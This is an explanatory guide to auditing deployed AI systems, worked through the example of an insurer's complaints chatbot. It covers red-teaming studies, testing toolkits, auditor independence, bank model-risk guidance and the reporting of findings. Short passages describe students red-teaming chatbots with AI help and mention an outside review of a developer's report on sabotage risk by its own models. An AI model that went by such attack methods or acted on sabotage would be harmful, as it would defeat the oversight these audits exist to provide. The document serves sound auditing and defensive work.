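| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

The students spent about 14 hours in total on each condition and reported, on average, one successful attack every 77 minutes without help and one every 17 minutes with it. Thirty students had a higher success rate with help, six had a lower one, and the other 35 had no success either way.

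The help widened the range of strategies each student tried more than the range the group tried. Even without it, the 71 students together tried every strategy at least once. A company with only one or two auditors might therefore benefit more than one with a large and varied team. Students who had no ideas liked the suggestions, but six said the suggestions had constrained their thinking. The agent's messages succeeded 19.1% of the time, compared with 12.9% for messages students wrote themselves while they had help, but this difference could be due to chance.

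The students didn't check the agents' work very carefully. The agent that looks for failures flagged 275 of the 310 messages sent with help, and students recorded the same type of failure for 264 of those 275. Students submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. One student admitted that with AI help "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

This makes the rise from 4.0% to 14.2% hard to interpret. The students themselves judged whether an attack had succeeded, and in the assisted session they could see the agent's assessment as they did so. Some of the increase probably came from better attacks, and some may have come from students being readier to call a reply a failure. The agent also seems to have raised many false alarms, since students counted only 51 of the 310 attacks as successful. They often kept its label for the type of failure even when they didn't count the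 attack as a success. Park and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that experts grade the conversations without knowing which session each came from.

The insurer can avoid some of this by having reviewers record their own verdict before they see the agent's. This takes longer, but the auditor can then measure how often the two verdicts differ. She could also plant a few wrong statements in the drafts and count how many the reviewers correct.

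Park and colleagues then showed the results to four practitioners who evaluate AI systems in online commerce. They wanted three things that a list of failures doesn't provide:

- **Coverage.** They wanted to know how many attempts had tested each kind of failure, including the unsuccessful ones. Three privacy failures in four attempts are much more worrying than three in 400.
- **Reproducible findings.** After a repair, they wanted to replay the same attack under the same conditions. The record should therefore contain the full conversation and the versions of both the chatbot and the auditing agents.
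- **Checks on the auditing agents.** They asked when someone had last updated the attack strategies and whether the suggestions were becoming repetitive. One said, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents."

The four people disagreed about which findings to pursue first. One started with the most severe, another with the most frequent, and a third would report privacy and fairness failures even if they were rare. Four people are too few to represent the profession, but each of these requests takes little effort to meet if the auditor plans for it before testing starts.

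Their concern about the auditing agents is reasonable. *CUAAudit* (2026) tested how well AI models judge whether agents that operate a computer have completed their tasks. Every model was substantially more accurate on a set of Mac tasks than on two other sets, one of them for Windows. Accurate models also didn't always report realistic confidence in their verdicts. An auditing agent that performs well on English web chats may therefore do worse on Polish emails, so the auditor should compare it with human graders on each.

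### Singapore's toolkit and pilots

Governments have also begun to provide tools and connect companies with testers. The AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit subsidiary of Singapore's media and technology regulator, ran a pilot in early 2025 that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications had to be live or about to launch, and the tests had to cover the whole application, not just the model.

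AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that participants rarely used off-the-shelf benchmark data, except to check public-facing applications for harmful content. Most created test cases for their specific use, and many added simulated or adversarial ones. They graded the results mainly with human reviewers and LLM judges. The report also recommends checking intermediate steps, such as which documents an application retrieved, because outputs alone may not show where a fault began.

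A tester at the firm AIQURIS said that running tests and computing numbers was "the easy part", and that the hard part was knowing which tests to run and how to interpret them. The pilot was meant to record how people test, so it offers little evidence about whether their tests caught the most serious faults. But it suggests that even companies with a specialist's help couldn't simply download a suitable test.

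The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. According to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), each test lasts up to three months and ends in a published report. The insurer could apply to have its assistant tested, but it would have to agree commercial terms with a tester. The programme does not provide testing software or regulatory approval.

Moonshot, the AI Verify Foundation's free software, combines benchmarks with adversarial testing. According to *aiverify moonshot*, users can use it through a web page and get a report with charts and a file of every prompt and response. Some tests also give a grade on a five-step scale. A good grade wouldn't show that the insurer's assistant meets its own 95% threshold, so the auditor would still need to count the results for her criterion.

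One AI Verify Foundation page says Moonshot helps compliance teams and system owners as well as developers, while the foundation's *Welcome to Moonshot's Documentation* calls it a tool for developers and security experts. The first installation probably does call for a developer or security expert, but a compliance officer could then run tests from the web interface.

### Tracing software and governance platforms

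*Tracing* software records the steps inside an application, such as the documents it retrieved and the tools it called. *AuditKIT* lists LangSmith, Arize Phoenix and MLflow among the platforms that developers use. The insurer's vendor would have to build one of these platforms into the assistant, so the auditor should ask whether it has done so and request an export of the traces. She can then find the document that caused a wrong answer. But the traces come from the vendor's own software, so she needs a separate record to confirm that a handover arrived.

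Other tools help people read large numbers of conversations. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Extensions* lists Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce that summarises, groups and searches transcripts of AI agents. Docent could help the insurer's auditor find conversations that resemble a known failure.

*Governance platforms* store the inventory, risk assessments, approvals and evidence for each legal duty. Compliance officers can usually use them without programming, because employees enter most of the information through forms. A dashboard may therefore mark complaints handling as compliant because someone uploaded a procedure. The auditor should find out what would change that status to non-compliant, and whether any test result could.

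*Who judges the judges?* (2026) argues that evaluation tools and governance frameworks are not yet connected. Developers optimise evaluation tools mainly for speed and low cost, and their results don't show whether a system complies with a rule. Governance frameworks set rules but provide no software to check compliance in operation. The paper proposes a system, GOVLLM, to connect the two.

Many claims about such products come only from the people who make them. techedt's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance* describes a quality index from the testing firm Resaro that rates systems on five levels. The index is promoted as giving results that non-technical managers can understand, and the supporting case studies come from the report that presents it. Before the insurer bought a tool based on such a claim, its auditor could ask for a trial on 50 conversations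 that people had already graded.

### What a compliance officer can run alone

*LLM-FACETS* (2026) argues that testing tools often exclude compliance officers and subject experts from evaluations the law requires them to perform, because the tools are complicated to install and using them takes programming skills. The paper offers a free alternative, which its developers checked against standard implementations of the same measures.

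Many tools also send data to outside services. If the insurer's auditor wants to grade real complaints with an LLM judge on another company's servers, EU data protection law requires a processing agreement with that company first, even for a trial of 20 conversations.

| Tool | What it needs | What it produces | Can a compliance officer run it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | Exported decisions or graded conversations | Failure rates and impact ratios | Yes |
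| Governance platform | Forms and documents from staff | Inventory, approvals, dashboards | Usually |
| Moonshot | A connection to the system | Charts, full responses, some grades | After an engineer sets it up |
| Tracing software | Code inside the application | A record of each step | Only to read the results |
| Fairlearn, AI Fairness 360 | Decisions and group membership | Fairness measures | No |
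| SHAP, LIME | Many queries to the model | Feature attributions | No |
| Inspect | A connection to the system and test cases | Scores and full conversations | No, but she can write cases and read results |
| Petri | A connection to the system and paid access to models | Conversations with scores from 1 to 10 | No, but she can write seeds and read results |

AI coding agents are making these divisions less strict. Inspect's developers now publish documentation for language models to read and instructions that help coding agents monitor tests and analyse the results. A compliance officer could ask such an agent to write the connection to the assistant. But if she can't read the code, she won't notice if it counts an error message as a successful handover. She should at least run the code on cases whose results she already knows.

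### A minimal set for the insurer's assistant

The insurer's auditor doesn't need a product from every category. This would be enough to check the complaints criterion:

| Task | Tool | Who sets it up |
|---|---|---|
| Store criteria, test cases and human grades | Spreadsheet | The auditor |
| Draw a random sample of conversations | A query on the full log | An engineer; the auditor checks the total |
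| Send test cases and save the replies | Inspect | An engineer, using the vendor's test account |
| Confirm that handovers arrived | The mail server's own log | The IT department |
| Calculate the upper confidence bound | Spreadsheet | The auditor |

She can do the last calculation in a spreadsheet, without statistics software. For 12 missed complaints out of 400, she enters =BETA.INV(0.95, 13, 388) and gets 0.048, the 4.8% bound from the earlier example. Here 13 is the number of misses plus one, and 388 is the number of complaints the assistant handed over.

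Before relying on this set, she should test it with about ten cases. These should include complaints that certainly reached the mailbox, ordinary questions, and at least one complaint the assistant is known to miss, such as one from a customer who closes the window immediately. If the tools report a handover for that last case, the scorer is probably checking whether the assistant requested a handover instead of whether the complaint arrived. An engineer needs to fix this before anyone runs the other 400 cases.

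Petri would be the first tool to add if the budget allows, because it might find kinds of complaint that nobody at the insurer has thought of. The company doesn't need a governance platform until it has more systems than it can track in a spreadsheet.

### The pull of what is easy to measure

Critics say audit tools steer auditors towards what software can count, and the 2023 collection supports them. Its performance tools included 63 for accuracy and safety, 33 for explainability and 27 for fairness, but only two for qualitative analysis. The researchers found few tools for testing privacy, whether people could challenge a decision, or whether a system worked at all. They also warned of *audit washing*, the use of an audit to make a bad practice look legitimate. For example, a company could measure the accuracy of software that predicts "criminality" from people's faces without asking whether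 anyone should build it.

*MonitrLLM* (2026) argues that fixed tests of language models capture only part of everyday use, in which people bring unusual requirements and decide for themselves whether an answer is good enough. It adds that adversarial testing depends on what testers think to try, and may not show how people cope with a failure in their ordinary work.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found no standardised data for tracking progress in fairness, privacy or explainability. It also cites research in which improving one quality made another worse, so a tool that measures only safety, for example, would miss a loss of accuracy.

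Defenders of tools can reply that people decide what a tool measures. Participants in Singapore's pilot wrote their own test cases, and Petri's users can add their own seeds and scoring rules. Software also saves time. If Inspect sends 400 complaints overnight, the auditor can spend the next day on interviews and reading. A count can also reveal harm that no single case shows, such as the assistant's low handover rate for Polish complaints.

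Tools can do what their defenders say, although people tend to use them in the way the critics describe. An auditor who starts by running the standard tests in Moonshot or Petri will mostly learn what concerned the people who wrote those tests. If she starts from her own criteria instead, she can write down which tool provides evidence for each one and see which criteria no tool covers.

For the insurer, the auditor can use Inspect to test whether complaints reach the team, and the mail server's log to measure how fast staff reply. Neither can show whether the reply solved the customer's problem, or whether the assistant persuaded someone with a valid claim to give up. To find out, the auditor could telephone 30 customers whose claims the insurer refused and ask what happened next.

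## Independence and work with data science teams

The insurer's auditor can call customers on her own, but for most other evidence she needs the people who run the assistant. The data science team knows which table holds the handovers, why one field is empty before April and which messages tend to cause errors. But the team also told management last quarter that the assistant hands over 97% of complaints, so it has a reason to avoid correcting that figure. The vendor's engineers know even more about the assistant, and they would lose more if the audit found faults in it.

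The people who understand a system best therefore have a stake in the audit's result, and people without a stake depend on them for data and explanations. An auditor who works apart from the team may misread a column and report a fault that doesn't exist. If she works alongside the team for three months, she may start to share its assumptions and stop asking why so few complaints are in Polish. Developers took part in nearly half of the integration audits that Davis and colleagues reviewed, so most auditors will face this problem at some point.

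### What independence means

*Independence* is an auditor's freedom to reach and report a conclusion without pressure from people who want a particular answer. It depends largely on who appoints and pays the auditor and who can end her contract. Internal auditors have direct access to the board, and Gomez and colleagues describe two more safeguards: they work outside the product teams, and their rewards don't depend on developing or launching the product.

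A *self-review threat* arises when an auditor judges work that she did or helped with, even if she is completely honest. If she designed a test and forgot about customers who close the chat window, she will probably forget about them again when she checks whether the test is complete.

Each kind of auditor has a different weakness:

| Auditor | Knowledge | Access | Credibility with outsiders | Likely source of bias |
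|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Knows the organisation and its history, perhaps less about AI | Staff, records and the deployer's own systems | Weaker, because she works for the auditee | Loyalty to colleagues or fear for her career |
| Hired external | Knows audit methods and how other companies compare, but has to learn the system | Whatever the contract allows | Usually stronger | The firm wants the auditee to hire it again |
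| Uncontracted | Knows what outputs and public records reveal | Usually outputs only | Strong on independence, but the auditee can reply that she misunderstood the system | She may need a striking result to publish |

Gomez and colleagues compare internal and outside auditing for companies that build the most advanced models. They warn that outsiders may see purely internal work as "marking one's own homework", and that an outside firm has a conflict of interest if it also sells the company advice or software. They favour a mixture, in which an internal head of audit plans the work and brings in outside specialists. Their preference is based on weighing these trade-offs, as they didn't measure which arrangement finds more faults.

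An external reviewer may not examine the evidence independently. When the evaluation organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed assumptions and inspected little of the sensitive evidence directly, according to Gomez and colleagues. This protected Anthropic's secrets, but METR had to trust many of the answers.

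Payment can also affect hired auditors. In *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who worked with AI at companies in Ireland and the UK. Some described auditors who discussed problems with a company before writing anything official, and staff whose bonuses depended on obtaining a certificate. Only two raised financial pressure on auditors to approve a company, and their example was ISO 27001, a certificate for information security. The interviews show how a conflict of interest can work, but they don't measure how common it is.

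### How American banks divide the work

Banks have used statistical models to make decisions for decades, and their regulators have worked out who should check what in more detail than most other regulators have. In April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7, with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

Its central idea is *effective challenge*, critical review by people who must have the expertise to find a model's faults, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get the model changed. The vendor's engineer has the expertise to challenge the insurer's assistant but isn't independent. A consultant may have both expertise and independence but lack standing, if the head of customer service can ignore her report. The internal auditor is independent and can take problems to the board,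 but she may not know enough about language models to recognise them.

The guidance gives different people different parts of the work. For a bank that scores loan applicants, it could look like this:

| Who | Job | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | State the model's purpose, choose data and methods, and test it | They test the score on applicants it has not seen |
| Users | Supply business knowledge and question odd results | A loan officer asks why a reliable customer scored so low |
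| Validators | Assess whether the model performs as expected, and find its limits | They compare predicted defaults with actual ones |
| Internal audit | Judge whether the other checks are rigorous and whether staff follow policy | She picks ten validations and finds out what anyone did about the problems in them |

Internal audit generally shouldn't repeat the developers' or validators' work. Repeating it wastes effort and creates a self-review threat, because an auditor who has validated a model can't impartially judge the bank's validation of it.

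The division assumes that someone has validated the model. Nobody at the insurer has, so its auditor has had to test the assistant herself. She should do this once, report the lack of validation as a finding and ask management to appoint a validator, so that management doesn't come to rely on her tests as its own control.

The regulators are flexible about where validators work. They warn of conflicting incentives between groups that develop models and groups that validate them, but say that the quality of a validation depends on its rigour rather than on the reporting structure. This flexibility is sensible for a small bank where only two people understand the model, but it also gives a large bank an excuse to let close colleagues check each other. An auditor can test whether the arrangement works by asking for examples of models that the validators rejected or forced the developers to change.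 If there are none in three years, the challenge is ineffective unless the developers are unusually good.

The same principles apply to models bought from vendors, even when the vendor keeps its code, data or methods secret. The bank, or an outside party, should validate the product, learn what it can about the product's design and underlying data, and compare its outputs with real outcomes. If the bank customises the model, it should document and justify the changes. The employer could apply all of this to its ranking tool.

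SR 26-2 is not binding, and the regulators say they won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they can still act if poor management of models leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving", so it covers a bank's credit score but would not cover a chat assistant like the insurer's. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

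The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announced that the agencies would ask for information about banks' use of AI, including the kinds excluded from the guidance. The OCC (2026) has since produced a framework for examiners on banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence". The framework covers customer service and includes a part on internal audit and independent challenge. State regulators supervise about 79% of American banks. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported in September that their umbrella group had published examination questions, document lists and risk tiers. Federal examiners were already asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). A bank that ignored the guidance because it is voluntary could therefore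 still face difficult questions from examiners.

### When supervisors rely on the auditor

Four days after SR 26-2 came out, the Federal Reserve's heads of supervision told examiners to stop running their own tests of whether a bank has fixed a problem if the bank's internal auditors have already confirmed the fix (Guynn and Williams, 2026, *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*). Examiners should instead assess the auditors' work and rely on it if it is satisfactory. They may test the fix themselves if the bank has no internal audit function, or if that function is ineffective or hasn't checked the fix. They should not wait to see whether the fix lasts, but should raise a new finding if it later fails.

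In *FRB's New Supervisory Operating Principles Impact on Internal Audit* (2025), Forvis Mazars describes an earlier version of this policy as a shift "from oversight to reliance" and expects tension when auditors and supervisors reach different conclusions. Xiao reported in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* (March 2026) that risk managers feared the United States was replacing supervisors with auditors, which could compromise the auditors' independence.

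The case for the policy is that two teams shouldn't do the same work, and that banks shouldn't wait months after fixing a problem. In July 2026 the Federal Reserve OIG (2026), the central bank's internal watchdog, found that supervisors had closed some findings several months after banks submitted their evidence. But it attributed the delay mainly to supervisors putting off their reviews until the next annual comparison of banks. Supervisors could have fixed that by reviewing the evidence sooner, while keeping their own tests.

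A second test can also catch many of the first test's mistakes, even if it is less accurate. Suppose internal auditors wrongly accept 10% of incomplete repairs, and examiners who run their own tests wrongly accept 20%. If their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly accept only 2% of incomplete repairs. An examiner who only reads the auditors' file will share many of their mistakes, so the combined rate could stay close to 10%.

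The April instructions are somewhat safer than the version that worried people in March. In 2025 the Federal Reserve told examiners to rely on internal audit whenever they rated the function satisfactory. Examiners must now also assess the auditors' check of the particular repair. Whether this is enough depends on how closely examiners look, and one who knows little about AI may struggle to see what a check of a model has left out.

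The policy also gives managers a stronger reason to press the internal auditor for her signature if it is enough to close a regulator's finding. She should therefore keep enough evidence for an examiner to repeat her test, even if an examiner is unlikely to do so.

### Working with the team, step by step

An auditor can get a great deal of help from a data science team without giving up her independence, provided that she keeps certain decisions to herself. The insurer's audit could go through seven steps:

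| Step | What the team can do | What the auditor must control alone |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Explain the system and its known weaknesses | The final choice of systems, criteria and period |
| Data request | Extract the data and explain the columns | What she asks for, and the check that it is complete |
| Walkthrough | Show how a case moves through the system | Which case they follow |
| Test environment | Build and maintain it | The test cases, and when she sends them |
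| Re-performance | Supply its code and answer questions | The whole calculation |
| Agreement on facts | Correct mistakes and add context | The conclusion and its severity |
| Retest | Repair the fault and explain the repair | The new cases and the verdict |

**Scoping.** Before she finalizes her plan, the auditor meets the team and asks what worries them about the assistant. Engineers often know about faults they haven't been given time to fix, and may be glad to have an auditor draw attention to them. She shouldn't let the team choose what she examines, because they may steer her, perhaps unintentionally, towards the parts they have maintained best.

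The auditor asks in writing for every conversation in the quarter, names the fields she needs and sets a deadline. An engineer runs the query while she watches, and she keeps a copy of the query with the data. They then spend an hour going through the columns together. Otherwise, she might not learn that a blank in the "handed over" column means "no" before April and "not recorded" from April on.

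In a walkthrough, the auditor picks a complaint, and the data science team shows her each record made in handling it. If the team chooses the complaint, she will probably see one that was handled well.

**Test environment.** The team sets up a copy of the assistant and records the version of each component. Nobody changes the copy until the auditor has finished, unless a fix is urgent, in which case the team tells the auditor immediately. The engineers need to know how many messages to expect, but not what the messages will contain.

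**Re-performance.** She now checks the team's figure of 97%, which it calculated from 485 handovers among 500 complaints. She can repeat the work in three ways, each relying less on the team than the one before:

| What she uses | What she could catch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The team's data and code | A figure that the code doesn't produce | 97.0% |
| The team's data and her own query | A mistake or hidden exclusion in the code | 92.4% |
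| Her own sample and reviewers | Complaints that the team never labelled as complaints | Possibly lower still |

The team's code had left out 28 complaints from customers who closed the window early, and the assistant had handed over only three of these. With them included, the assistant had handed over 488 of 528 complaints, or 92.4%. If she had rerun the code and done nothing else, she would have got 97.0% and might have concluded that the figure was right.

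**Agreement on facts.** The auditor sends the team a list of factual statements, such as "the assistant handed over 488 of 528 complaints," and gives it a week to reply. If an engineer shows that six of the missed complaints were the team's own test messages, the auditor verifies this, removes them and gets 488 of 522, or 93.5%. The team may also argue that customers who close the window shouldn't count. Her figure stands, because this is a disagreement about the criterion, which includes abandoned conversations and which management approved before the test. She keeps both drafts and the reason for every change. This record distinguishes checking facts from the unofficial conversations that McCormack and colleagues heard about.

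After the repair, she retests the system on the old failures to see whether the team fixed those cases. She also sends complaints the team hasn't seen, to check whether it fixed the underlying fault.

If the insurer has no data science team, the vendor's engineers would have to do that team's share of the work, and the auditor would need the access rights in the contract to get their time.

### A start-up's workshop on the AI Act

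Engineers are more likely to help with an audit if they see a point in it. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied developers' views of legal requirements at a start-up that makes AI software for training and supporting industrial workers. About ten people there worked in development and related roles. None of the company's products were high-risk under the EU's AI Act, but its leaders wanted to prepare in case a later product was.

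In November 2025, eight staff met for 90 minutes, the longest the company was willing to pay for: three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner. Jarvers, the company's AI governance officer, presented 14 requirements drawn from the Act. The staff split into three groups, wrote down what they already did about each requirement and suggested what else they could do. Then they placed the suggestions on a grid according to effort and benefit. Their responses fell into three patterns:

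| Pattern | Example | How the staff saw it |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement matches what developers want | Logging | They already wanted logs to trace errors that customers reported |
| Existing practice already meets it | Telling users that they are dealing with AI | The product's names, icons and introductory messages already did this |
| It seems disconnected from their work | Technical documentation, formal risk management, data governance | They saw paperwork for auditors, or couldn't tell what the law wanted from them |

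Developers rated a requirement as valuable if it helped users or themselves. They rated the three requirements in the last row as low benefit and high effort, and called the value of technical documentation beyond compliance "negligible". Part of the trouble was that the Act promises small companies a simplified documentation form, which still didn't exist eighteen months after the law was enacted. The company also used other firms' models instead of training its own, so staff didn't know what the rules about training data required of them.

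After the workshop, the company turned the suggestions into a 12-month plan and added the tasks to the software it uses for other development work. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos followed three of the tasks closely for eight weeks. The team installed Langfuse, a free program that records each step an AI application takes, and one engineer reported that they could now "trace exactly what happened" when a customer complained. The company also reviewed how its product tells users about AI, decided no change was needed and documented that decision. The third task was to set up a regular process for writing technical documentation.

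Some participants left with a better opinion of regulation, and one saw it less as a "necessary evil". But in a survey afterwards, seven of the eight agreed that governance competes with product quality for time and money. Four wanted to decide on governance work and carry it out together with the governance officer, and two wanted to help carry it out.

This is weak evidence about companies in general. It comes from one small firm that already held two management certificates and had chosen to prepare early. Jarvers designed the workshop, ran it and had a professional interest in its success, and the staff knew that a colleague would read their answers. An outside researcher helped to run it and took separate notes, and Papakyriakopoulos, who had no connection with the company, reviewed the work every week. These precautions help, but Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos acknowledge that the risk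 of bias remains. They also didn't test whether the company's AI behaved better afterwards or whether the new attitudes lasted.

The patterns are still useful for planning an audit. An auditor will probably get good evidence most easily where the developers need it too, so she should ask for the logs and test results they already use before asking them to fill in a form. When she needs a document that helps only her, she can explain what she will check with it. She should be most careful with the second pattern, because a team that decides its existing practice is good enough has reviewed its own work. To check the team's judgement, she would have to ask some users whether they had realised they were talking to an AI system.

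### AstraZeneca's audit in 2021

*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) is one of the most detailed accounts of auditors and technical staff working together, though it predates today's language models. Mökander and Floridi followed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months, sat in on meetings and interviewed 18 people. The company had published ethical principles for AI in November 2020 and wanted to know how far its staff had adopted them. Its internal audit function coordinated the audit in late 2021, and an outside professional services firm carried it out. Gomez and colleagues later recommended this mixed arrangement.

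Staff disagreed about scope from the beginning. The internal auditors wanted a broad definition of AI to avoid overlooking risks, while some managers and statisticians feared extra bureaucracy for methods they had used for years. "We are not doing any AI projects," one manager objected. The company settled this with a list of examples instead of a definition. The list excluded an ordinary statistical test in a data analysis but included an automated test that helped assign patients to groups in a clinical trial.

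This was practical, but the company still had no full inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business to select projects for closer examination, which is the choice an auditor most needs to make herself. They also depended on others for access to training data. An employee told them that the data belonged to a partner company and that he or she had tried to get access "but without success", and the auditors couldn't see it either.

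The most productive moments came when the auditors and the company's experts discussed how to measure a property of a particular model, such as fairness. The auditors asked open questions instead of working through a yes/no checklist, and one auditor said the best information came from listening to an answer and following it up. Before the audit started, managers who knew it was coming began to talk to their teams about the principles. Some staff worried that the company was preparing for the audit instead of improving its practices.

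The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of work, but nobody tested a model. The auditors relied on interviews and sample documents, and one employee who had expected more wondered what the audit had to do with AI. Mökander and Floridi defend the approach as a way to examine how a company manages quality without access to secret code, but they accept that it can't verify what a system does once it is in use.

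AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate, which may have made the account more favorable, although it reports the missing inventory and the missing data. The study describes the difficulties of an audit but didn't measure the audit's effect on AstraZeneca's AI systems. An insurer with 2,000 hours could cover governance in much less time and use the rest for tests.

More recent interviews suggest that other companies find cooperation difficult too. Ten of the 15 people McCormack and colleagues interviewed described departments that communicated poorly or worked in isolation. Compliance teams were often cut off from the people who operated the AI systems, and some departments saw compliance as paperwork that another department should do. A few companies had set up cross-departmental committees. Such a committee can help an auditor find the right engineer, but she shouldn't vote on decisions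 she will have to audit later.

### Three hard cases

The insurer's auditor can't read the AI assistant's code, so the data science team lends her an engineer for six months. This gives her expertise that she would otherwise have to buy. But the engineer helped to connect the assistant to the complaints mailbox last year, and would be checking their own work if they audited that connection. Gomez and colleagues recommend a *cooling-off period*, during which people who move into audit don't examine controls they recently helped to design. Internal auditors conventionally wait at least 12 months.

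A cooling-off period addresses the conflict of interest from the engineer's past work, but in six months they will return to a manager who decides their pay and may remember an embarrassing finding. The auditor could ask for an engineer from a team that has nothing to do with the assistant, or have the engineer work on a different system. If only this engineer understands the code, they can explain it and help the auditor write queries, while she or someone else chooses the cases, checks the results and decides what they mean. The audit report should mention the arrangement.

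An auditor has a conflict if the data science team asked her to help write tests last year and now runs them before every update. The tests have become one of the insurer's controls, so she has to judge whether her own work is good enough. She may not notice that the tests contain no Polish complaints, because she didn't think of Polish when she wrote them. The team has also seen her cases, so the assistant may do better on them than on new ones. There is no conflict if she wrote the tests for her own audit.

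She could avoid this by giving advice without doing the work. For example, she could tell the team that its tests should cover every language the insurer offers, but leave design work, such as writing the 50 Polish complaints, to the team. The line between advice and design isn't always clear, and refusing to help at all would leave the insurer with worse tests. If she has already written the complaints, a colleague should assess the test set, and she could still audit everything else. A company with only one auditor could pay an outside specialist for a day or two to assess it.

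**A vendor may answer only through its sales staff.** The auditor asks how the vendor tested the assistant on complaints, and an account manager replies that it "performs excellently across all languages". The account manager probably earns more if the insurer renews its contract, and may never have spoken to the engineers who ran the tests. Even an honest reply is only second-hand evidence from inquiry. Ten of the people McCormack and colleagues interviewed said they had to have blind faith that other companies complied with the rules, and some doubted that even a visit to the supplier would tell them enough.

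She can ask for things that a salesperson can't make up on the spot, such as the test file, the date of the test, the name of the engineer who ran it and the number of complaints in each language. She should send the questions in writing and set a deadline. She can also test the claim herself. The assistant's low handover rate for Polish complaints already contradicts it.

An auditor can't answer some questions from outside the vendor, such as whether it uses the insurer's conversations to train other customers' assistants. If the vendor sends no evidence by the deadline, she should record the question as unanswered, even if the account manager has reassured her by phone. The head of customer service must then decide whether to keep using the assistant without an answer. Mentioning that the contract is due for renewal may prompt the vendor to make its engineers available.

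## What an audit report can claim and whether it leads to change

The insurer's auditor now has test results, logs, interview notes and at least one question the vendor never answered. She has to use them to write a report that the head of customer service can act on and that doesn't lead other readers to trust the assistant more than the evidence justifies.

### The parts of a finding

A *finding* is a documented gap between a criterion and what the evidence shows. Auditors conventionally write it in five parts. The finding about complaints could look like this:

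| Part | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | What should happen? | The assistant passes at least 95% of complaints to the complaints team each quarter |
| Condition | What did happen? | It passed on 488 of 522 complaints (93.5%) |
| Cause | Why? | 25 of the 34 missed complaints came from customers who closed the chat window early, and the vendor's software forwards only open conversations |
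| Consequence | What harm does it do? | Nobody answered 34 customers, and the insurer may have missed legal deadlines |
| Recommendation | What should change? | By 30 November, the vendor forwards every complaint, whether or not the window is open, and the insurer contacts the 34 customers |

The cause is usually the hardest part to get right, and the repair depends on it. If the auditor had written that the model doesn't recognise complaints, the vendor might have rewritten the model's instructions, and complaints from customers who close the window would still not have been forwarded. Forwarding those 25 complaints would have raised the rate to 513 of 522, or 98.3%. The insurer has already committed to adding a complaint button if the assistant misses its target, but a customer who closes the window in anger won't press it.

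In her recommendation, the auditor states what the repair must achieve and leaves the design to the vendor, so that she doesn't later have to judge her own solution. Management then replies in writing. It can agree and name someone responsible for the repair, dispute the facts, or accept the risk and leave the fault unrepaired. The auditor includes the reply in the report so the board can see whether a manager has decided not to fix the fault.

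### How much assurance a report gives

The standard ISAE 3000 distinguishes two levels of assurance. *Reasonable assurance* is high but not absolute. The auditor gathers enough evidence to state her conclusion positively: "In our opinion, the assistant met the criterion." *Limited assurance* takes less work, often mainly interviews and a review of the auditee's own figures. The auditor states her conclusion negatively: "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the assistant did not meet the criterion."

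To give reasonable assurance about complaints, the auditor would need a random sample from the full log, reviewers who agree on what a complaint is, a separate record of which handovers arrived, and evidence that she tested the version customers use. To give limited assurance, she could interview the complaints team, follow a few cases and check whether management's monthly figures look plausible. She might then truthfully report that nothing came to her attention and still have missed the problem with closed windows, because management's figures left out the affected customers.

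Reasonable assurance differs from 95% statistical confidence, which covers only chance variation in the sample. The auditor has to deal separately with other risks, such as a falsified log or a reviewer who overlooks complaints.

Financial auditors also have standard ways of reporting that something is wrong or missing. ISA 705, the international standard on modified opinions, provides for three, and they adapt easily to AI:

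| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, or clean | She has enough evidence and found no significant failure | The assistant met every criterion |
| Qualified | A failure or a gap in the evidence is significant but confined to one area | It met the criteria except for complaints in Polish |
| Adverse | Failures are significant and widespread | It missed complaints in every language |
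| Disclaimer, or refused opinion | She lacks evidence, and the gap could affect the whole conclusion | The vendor holds the only logs and won't release them |

An auditor needs strong evidence for an adverse opinion too, since she is claiming that the system fails. A disclaimer is appropriate when she can't tell whether it does.

For companies that build the most advanced models, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four *AI Assurance Levels* based on how much the auditor takes on trust. At the first level, which the paper describes as the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells her and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, she has more non-public information and examines the whole organisation. At the fourth, which like the third is not yet feasible, she could rule out significant deception by the company. Two clean opinions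 can depend to very different degrees on the company's honesty, and a scale like this lets readers see the difference when the wording of the opinions doesn't show it.

### When the auditee refuses access

Every audit leaves something out. The insurer's auditor may have excluded telephone calls from the start, and the insurer may have deleted the spring conversations before she arrived. Her report should list such limits next to the criteria they affect. A specific statement such as "We did not examine calls" helps readers decide what to trust, but a general statement that the audit had limitations doesn't.

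A refusal is harder to handle, because the auditee may be hiding something. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that when a company refuses access without adequate justification, auditors should make *adverse inferences*, meaning they should assume the missing evidence would have counted against the company. Courts sometimes reason this way about a party that destroys documents. The argument is that if refusing had no consequences, a company with a bad test result would always do better to withhold it.

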